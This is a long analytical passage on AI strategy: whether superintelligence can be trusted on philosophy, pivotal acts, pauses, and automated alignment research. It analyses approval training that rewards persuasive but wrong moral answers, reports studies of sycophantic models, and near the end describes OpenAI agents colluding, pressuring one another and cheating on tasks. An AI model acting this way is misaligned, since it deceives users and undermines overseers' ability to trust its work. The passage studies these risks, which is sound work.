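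Suppose two groups each control half of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, including half of the 100 nearest. The first group cares mainly about keeping the galaxies near home unspoiled, so 90% of what it wants depends on those 100. The second wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If the groups don't trade, each gets about half of what it wants. If the first swaps all its distant galaxies for the second's nearby ones, the first gets 90% and the second gets almost 100%. A superintelligence could be very good at finding deals like this, which don't require anyone to change their basic values.

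Trade can't help much if both groups want the same galaxies for different purposes. If one wants to fill them with bliss and the other with Carlsmith's patterns of light, each gets about half. A group could also gain a great deal by threatening to fill its galaxies with suffering unless others paid it, as in Cederborg's objection to the random dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats could wipe out the gains from trade or even leave everyone worse off. More intelligence helps people make threats as well as deals, so its value here depends on the institutions around it.

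### Why philosophy is hard to teach with feedback

Whichever theory is right, people would have to decide whether to believe what a superintelligence told them. Dai, who objected to Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, thinks this is a large part of the problem. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he says that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He lists five ways to get them. He thought of the first three himself, and other people came up with the last two later:

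- People solve the problems first and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning itself, and program that in.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone stops technological progress for a long reflection.
- AIs obey their users, enough of whom care about getting philosophy right.

Dai doesn't claim the list is complete, but he expects something to go wrong with each of them.

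This is hard partly because philosophy has no agreed method. A mathematician can end an argument with a proof that others can check. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no such procedure. Any argument may meet an objection, and that objection may meet another. He compares philosophy to a computer that can change its output at any time. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether it has done so yet.

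One plausible old definition of knowledge, for example, was true belief held for good reason. But if you read the time from a clock without realising that it stopped exactly twelve hours ago, your belief is true and you have good reason for it, yet most people would say you don't know the time. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this kind in 1963. Before that, somebody who accepted the definition would have had no sign that it was wrong.

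The lack of a signal matters because developers train AIs partly on human approval. Suppose an AI can give people either the correct answer to a moral question, which is unfamiliar and which they approve of 60% of the time, or a wrong but very persuasive one, which they approve of 90% of the time. With probability *c*, somebody later discovers that the persuasive answer is wrong, and it earns nothing:

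reward(correct) = 0.6

reward(persuasive) = (1 − c) × 0.9

The correct answer earns more only if *c* is above one third. In mathematics, a proof checker makes *c* equal to 1, so a persuasive but wrong answer earns nothing. For basic values, *c* may be close to 0. Training would then favour persuasion, even if nobody intended this and the AI had no wish to deceive.

The last approach on Dai's list, in which AIs obey their users, has the same weakness. An optimistic commenter expected users who cared about philosophy to ask their AIs not to corrupt their values. Dai replied that an AI might have to ask its users about many things it was unsure of, and that the questions themselves could change what they value. The commenter suggested that the AI hold back the risky questions until it and its users had worked out a theory of corruption. That seems sensible, but the theory would also be philosophy,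 and people would have to judge it with the AI's help.

Dai's argument also assumes that a good future needs a lot of philosophy. Another commenter pointed out that physicists got extremely precise predictions from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, without making its mathematics fully consistent. Perhaps people could get a pretty good future without finishing philosophy. Dai accepts that there is a significant chance of this but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. In terms of the earlier dispute over value, rough answers may be enough on an easygoing view, but on a fussy view a small philosophical mistake could lose nearly everything.

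### Learning from questions with known answers

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple theories. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, such as problems in mathematics, science and forecasting. Then they would put the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best.

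The plan would reveal many bad habits of thought, but it might not distinguish between two AIs that were equally brilliant at physics and disagreed about whether adding happy people makes the world better. If that disagreement came from different starting intuitions that made no difference to physics, the two would score the same on the tests. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reasoning well may not be enough without the right intuitions. But he expects a superintelligence to lack some common human biases, such as our difficulty caring a million times as much about a million deaths as about one.

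How far the plan can work depends on how different philosophy is from other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is much less unusual than most people believe. He says it isn't a natural science, but neither are mathematics and computer science. If he's right, methods that make AI good at other sciences have a fair chance of making it good at philosophy. Dai finds it suspicious that the same methods would happen to work for both, since people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does.

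People could also grade philosophical work directly, because it's usually easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers grade AIs for the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best of these AIs, by then somewhat better than their graders, would grade the next generation, and so on.

Each generation has to choose its successors well. If each had a 95% chance of choosing successors that were actually better, the chance that the first 20 all did so would be only 36%, though later generations might notice and repair some earlier mistakes. In an episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The episode also covered the danger that graders would reject moral reasoning because its conclusions seemed weird. For example, graders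 in a society that took slavery for granted might have marked down the best arguments against it.

### Debate, agreement and understanding

Another idea is to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Researchers who favour debate hope it's harder to defend a false claim than to expose it. In a dispute over a long calculation, the debaters could narrow their disagreement to a single line, and the judge could check that line without following the rest. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps, so they may not be able to narrow a disagreement in this way. Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical question. A judge who stopped after ten rounds might learn only which AI was ahead at that point. Even so, the judge would hear objections that a single persuasive AI would have left out.

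If very different AIs reached the same conclusion, that would also be some evidence for it. One commenter on Dai's essay proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with one another and with groups of careful humans. Dai answered that all of them could fail on classes of problems nobody had thought of yet. AIs trained on the same human writing could also agree because they had learned the same mistake.

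Dai would prefer people to understand what they are doing in philosophy about as well as they do in mathematics. He divides philosophy into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and being changed by them in ways that affect which ideas one proposes and accepts next. Machine learning might copy the evaluation. The other two parts would be harder to copy, because there are few examples of really new ideas to learn from and nobody writes down how an argument changed the way they think. If developers copied only the evaluation and then searched for the ideas that scored highest, the search could find ideas that exploited errors in the copy, just as an AI searching for the best possible burrito might exploit errors in how it scores burritos.

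Some readers doubted that people could understand philosophical reasoning before solving many philosophical problems. Dai thinks a general method can be easier to find than a particular answer. For instance, a programmer might give an AI a good theory of decision-making and let it solve a decision problem that the programmer didn't understand. He still regards this as a small chance of a large benefit. There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, only ways that people happen to endorse. In that case people would have to choose one before handing the work to an AI, because there would be no correct way for a smarter AI to discover.

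In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill finds some hope in the thought that a good enough method of moral reasoning is probably a much broader target than a good enough set of values. An AI using a slightly wrong method may discover its mistakes, while an AI with slightly wrong values will tend to protect them. But he doubts that companies will build AIs that are morally uncertain and want to do whatever turns out to be good, because companies want their models to give predictable moral judgments and stay out of controversy.

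### How language models do on moral questions

Tests of language models show how easily people can confuse approval with correctness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and advice on the same dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is impressive, but we would also expect it from a model that had become better at sounding wise. The study measured what people thought of the advice, and nobody had an independent measure of whether it was good.

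Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on personal conflicts, including posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When given each side of the same conflict, the models told both people they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases. Those answers can't show who was at fault. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced a similar tendency in small models but didn't eliminate it.

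In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they were also more inclined to do nothing, even when acting would do more good. In a follow-up study, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. People didn't show this bias. Comparisons of models before and after chatbot training suggested that the training was the cause. If so, this is a small example of training for acceptable behaviour making a model's moral reasoning worse.

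If intelligence is a universal problem-solver, as Soares suggests, we would expect models that are good at science to be good at moral reasoning too. Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested this with *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid, such as noticing who would be affected. A model's results in mathematics, coding and science didn't predict how well it met these criteria. This casts some doubt on Shulman's plan, which chooses an AI by its performance on that kind of question, though his plan concerns superintelligences that reason in deliberately different ways.

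Companies have since replaced the models in the 2025 studies, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Anyone can also tell that an adviser is unreliable if it sides with both parties or changes its answer when the question is reworded. But a superintelligence could pass every test of consistency and still be wrong, and none of these studies shows how anyone would detect that.

### Letting people decide for themselves

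Some people would object to asking a superintelligence even if it were reliable. They think humanity should work out its own future, just as an adult should choose her own career even if her parents would choose better. A constitution also gets some of its authority from the agreement of the people who live under it, and a machine can't supply that agreement, however good its draft is.

Soares can accept much of this, since he thinks an aligned AGI might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices back to people. They might rely on it for facts and to work out the consequences of their principles, but settle questions of basic value themselves. If a future is good partly because people chose it, an AI that chose for them would destroy some of the value it was meant to protect, and a well-aligned AI would take that into account.

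But somebody has to decide where the guardrails go. An AI that stops people from creating minds that suffer must already have decided which minds can suffer. It could also influence the choices it leaves to people. Suppose 60% of citizens would vote to fill the empty galaxy with digital minds if the AI called them "our descendants", but only 40% would if it called them "our software". The AI has to call them something, and a superintelligence would know how the vote would go in each case, so it would know that its description would decide the result.

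The same is true of human advisers to a lesser degree, and people don't usually conclude that leaders should do without them. MacAskill says we would rather have a president whose advisers have good characters than one surrounded by cronies. He wants AI to push back when its users have narrow aims, but to leave the decision to them. He recognises that AI might produce sophisticated arguments for so many false claims that people wouldn't know which systems to trust. But he guesses that society is more likely to fail by relying on AI advice too little than too much.

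He also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, particularly where nobody yet knows the right decision. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living generation. If a persuasive AI talked one generation into a mistake, the next would at least have to reconsider it. Expiry would help little if the mistake was to create trillions of digital minds with the right to vote, because those minds could vote on the renewal.

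## Whether a bounded task can come first and buy time

People wouldn't have to judge a superintelligence's advice yet if they could put off building one. In 2022 Soares proposed that one of the first AGIs carry out a single task that would stop AGI from spreading. Under his plan, humanity would then take as long as it needed to solve the "hard" problem. People in MIRI's circle call such a task a pivotal act.

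This works only if people can aim an AGI strong enough to do the task, the restriction lasts, whoever controls the AGI gives up the power it brings, and people use the time well. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the plan would have a 41% chance of working. If each had a 50% chance, the plan would have a 6% chance. Partial success would still be worth something, since a restriction that failed after 20 years would have given people that time.

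### Strong enough to do the job

MIRI described the plan in a 2017 strategy document. A careful project would build an AGI with only the abilities it needed to end the period of acute danger. The AGI might scan researchers' brains so that copies of them could work at high speed, or invent defensive technology.

In a later online discussion, one participant drafted an order that someone might give such an AGI. The order is to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption to the world order as possible, and to interpret all of this as the user intends. This is much shorter than a theory of what is good, but "as little disruption as possible" requires a working impact measure, and "as the user intends" requires an AI that reliably does what people mean. The task does at least have an end, because the AGI only has to hand over the ability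 and people then shut the projects down, whereas an order to *keep* shutting projects down would give the AGI a task with no end.

A task like this may need almost as much capability as an open-ended goal. To stop every determined government and company, an AGI might need to outwit all of them, along with any AIs they had already built. Soares's two problems involve different goals, but much of the danger comes from the capability. If a sharp left turn happens at the level of capability a pivotal act requires, the bounded goal won't prevent it. The makers wouldn't have to explain what a good future is, but they'd still face most of the other difficulties.

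A partial answer is that a system can be very capable in one area and weak in another. Yudkowsky has described a kind of Task AGI that would understand matter extremely well but model human minds as little as possible. It might be able to design a brain scanner and still be bad at deceiving people. This design suits tasks that involve inventing something, but finding hidden projects would require understanding the people hiding them. Today's language models would also be a poor starting point, since they learn a great deal about people from human writing.

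A team might also wrongly believe it has succeeded. One researcher, who thinks Task AGI is a bad plan because it is so difficult, conceded that experts might still be able to tell whether they had solved the problem. He compared it to cryptography, where amateurs often trust bad ciphers but experts can build systems that are probably secure against particular attacks. AI developers have no comparable theory. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the operators at Chernobyl had a reactor that scientists understood and safety manuals, which they neglected, while AI developers have no such manual. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence first. So the plan's best-known advocates no longer want anyone to try it with present methods.

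### How long a restriction could last

Suppose a restriction has a 1% chance of failing each year. It then has a 90% chance of lasting 10 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. At that rate it would almost certainly fail before a long reflection ended, so humanity would have to solve the "hard" problem within decades or make the restriction much more reliable over time.

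The brain-scanning task has an advantage here. If the copies thought a thousand times faster than people, they could do a thousand years of research in one year, and the restriction would have a 99% chance of holding for that year. But researchers who could think that fast would themselves be enormously powerful, and everyone else would have to trust them.

### Who gives up the power

Yudkowsky calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a Task AGI, meaning that it may tempt its users in ways that a sovereign wouldn't. A sovereign's builders are tempted mainly while building it, when they may not yet have any special power. The users of a Task AGI can give it new orders every day, and after a successful pivotal act nobody else would have anything like it.

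Suppose 20 people control the AGI, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of trying to keep it for themselves. If any one of them can give it orders, there is about a one in three chance each year that somebody tries. If an order needs 15 signatures, a lone defector can't give one alone. But the users may not act independently. They might persuade one another, perhaps correctly, that the world isn't ready for them to stop.

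Even well-intentioned people could misjudge what to do with sudden, vast power. The participant who drafted the order imagined highly competent and cautious users, whose act would prevent such mistakes. Another replied that such users would be less likely to make a mistake, but the plan would depend on their judgement just as much. A sovereign depends less on its users and more on having exactly the right goal from the start.

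Giving up the AGI may also conflict with keeping the restriction in place. If its users deleted it, somebody would still need a way to stop the next project. The users could give an international body that power, but it would then face the same temptation.

### Whether one group should impose it

Many people would object to a pivotal act even if they trusted the group that carried it out. The act could disable computers belonging to companies and governments that never agreed to it. A government that learned of a private group's plan might seize the project or start a faster one of its own.

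In the plan's defence, anybody who builds a misaligned AGI also imposes the result on everyone. If the only choice were between an unapproved restriction and extinction, most people would presumably choose the restriction. But the group itself would decide whether those were the only options, and it would have a strong interest in concluding that they were. A halt that governments agreed on would also coerce people who opposed it, but its terms would be public and later governments could change them.

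This objection was part of a dispute in 2025 about what MIRI had originally planned. Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, said that around 2013 MIRI still meant to build a world-altering "Friendly AI", its name for an aligned superintelligence. He thought this was a bad strategy even by what people knew then, because a small team would face safety problems it couldn't see. Another critic said the plan would probably have taken power from some governments and might have ended with MIRI taking over the world. A researcher who had joined the field later instead remembered thinking mostly about limited tasks and regarding sovereigns as a good test case for thought experiments.

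The record mostly supports Dai. The institute's founding mission in 2000 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and the coherent extrapolated volition that Yudkowsky described in 2004 was a goal for a sovereign. In a video from about 2011, he said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" was his institute. By 2013 the mission called for MIRI to build such a system only "as necessary", and its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped it wouldn't be necessary. Participants in the dispute put the switch to Task AGI sometime between 2014 and 2016.

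MIRI had therefore retreated to "easy, then hard" from a plan to do something like the "hard" problem first. Dai's side suspected that the new plan might be as mistaken as the old one. MIRI's change of plan is weak evidence for that suspicion, but it has since abandoned the new plan too. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and since 2023 it has put policy first.

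### What people would do with the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that studying the risks of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

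According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would have companies use the time to improve their day-to-day security and monitoring, work on alignment, study what happens inside models and develop better tests. All of this could help with the "easy" problem, but none of it addresses what the future should look like.

That question has only recently attracted much attention. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197*, in December 2026, that people were at last discussing what humanity would do with an aligned superintelligence. Many of them, including Zvi, don't want to hand the future over to AI, but he says that ruling this out isn't a plan. People who gained a century might instead spend it on the technical problems they know how to work on. They might also need more capable systems to learn from. Soares's original plan would at least leave them with one AGI to study,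 whereas an early halt would leave them with whatever models existed at the time.

### Stopping without an AGI

MIRI now wants governments to do what the pivotal act was supposed to do. It argues publicly that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reports that Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and favour specialised uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. In an interview published in October 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 50%, but said it wasn't inevitable. If a halt worked, it wouldn't depend on aiming an AGI at anything, so nobody would have to solve the "easy" problem first.

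The best case for a halt relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which some of them explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training. Governments would phase out the old chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Anyone evading the pause would need to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years undetected.

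The researchers think the pause could last for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose it takes 200,000 chips to train a dangerous model today. If that number halves every two years, someone evading the pause will need 6,250 after a decade. If it halves every year, they will need only about 200, which would be far easier to hide. A pause could therefore give humanity a valuable decade, but it would be hard to extend for as long as Soares's "hard" problem might need.

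Politics is a more immediate obstacle. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, which interviewed two of the researchers, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to verify that China has stopped. The brothers expect the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI disaster, perhaps one that kills two million people, and want the means of enforcement ready by then. If Soares is right about the danger, the first great disaster could kill everyone.

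### Slowing down instead

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a more modest proposal. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but doesn't say that anyone should use them yet. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan.

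Amodei wants companies to slow down now. His September 2026 essay proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between democratic countries and, where possible, agreements with authoritarian ones. He says pacing doesn't mean halting, and his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. The November essay adds a proposal for a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait and delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

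These measures would provide much less time than Soares's plan requires. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, and Anthropic's training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks people need many years to make the risk very small. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, and to resume slowly only if China seems determined to race.

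The US might be able to act alone for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If so, an American slowdown would deprive them of some of that help. This weakens the argument that any slowdown would give China the lead, but even 14 months is far less than many years.

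Supporters of a global halt also disagree about what to do while there isn't one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi describes a dispute with the writer Scott Alexander, who supports a halt but doesn't want to tell companies, their staff and countries to stop regardless of what others do. Alexander thinks a global halt probably won't happen, and that humanity's survival may then depend on how seriously the leading companies take alignment. Zvi answers that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company could stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The company would lose less by going first this way, but it would have to decide how long to wait.

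### Letting AI do the alignment research

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems could also do alignment research, people might not need a pivotal act. Today's AI would help align a slightly more capable system, which would help align the next one. Each research project would be bounded, and people could stop whenever the results looked wrong. Some early evidence supports this plan, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models.

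Carlsmith thinks that automating alignment research safely is very important, and that people have a real chance of doing it. He separates experimental research, where people can test the results, from conceptual research, where they have to rely much more on argument. He is more hopeful about automating experimental research, and thinks this could then help people automate conceptual research. But if an AI made a subtle conceptual mistake that people missed, the AI could pass the mistake on to every later system.

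AI that speeds up alignment research would probably speed up other AI research too. Suppose that at today's pace researchers need ten years to solve alignment but five to build a dangerous AGI. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, they will solve alignment in a year and build the dangerous AGI in six months. To solve alignment first, they would have to speed it up more than twice as much as the work on AGI.

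Waiting periods could help with this, because a company could use its new model for safety research before using it to build the next one. Lifland doubts that it would be enough. He calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and doesn't think they put us within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. At the end of 2026, automated alignment research looks like a good use of time gained in other ways, but there is little evidence that it could remove the need for that time.

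### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build an AGI that pursues goals of its own. He expected developers to automate one research task after another until AI could provide almost any service people wanted, including developing new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superintelligent translator might know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and each job would end. AI could still improve very quickly through a research process that people direct, without needing an agent to rewrite itself. Since this process could produce any new service on request, he saw little reason to add an open-ended agent.

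Drexler thought AI could give strategic advice in the same way. If developers reward an AI adviser for what happens after clients follow its advice, it has a reason to manipulate those clients. Developers could instead reward it for describing several options, with the likely costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice to the client. He conceded that competition might still favour advisers that tell clients what they want to hear.

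In this scenario, people might never have to give one system an open-ended goal, so they might never need to solve the "hard" problem in Soares's form. But the approach relies on nobody building a dangerous agent anyway. Drexler admitted that powerful AI services could make such agents easier to build and could also help people with bad intentions. He hoped that AI security services would keep the agents under control. Drexler's services resemble the specialised AI that Soares now favours, except that they would automate AI research itself, which Soares's halt would presumably prevent.

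By the end of 2026, part of Drexler's picture had come true. Companies use AI in their own research, and according to Amodei it can't yet build its successors without people. But the same companies also sell general-purpose agents, and some agents given bounded tasks have gone beyond their limits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of OpenAI's agents chose leaders, pressured one another and worked together to cheat on their tasks. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it. Better barriers between the agents might have prevented the incident, so it doesn't refute him, but it shows that developers can't assume many separate systems will act independently.

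People might also want a service that tells them what the future should look like, but building one they could trust would still mean solving much of the "hard" problem. Without such a service, people would have to decide for themselves. Drexler thought controlling AI systems' choices would be relatively tractable, which would leave the question of how people choose to use those systems.
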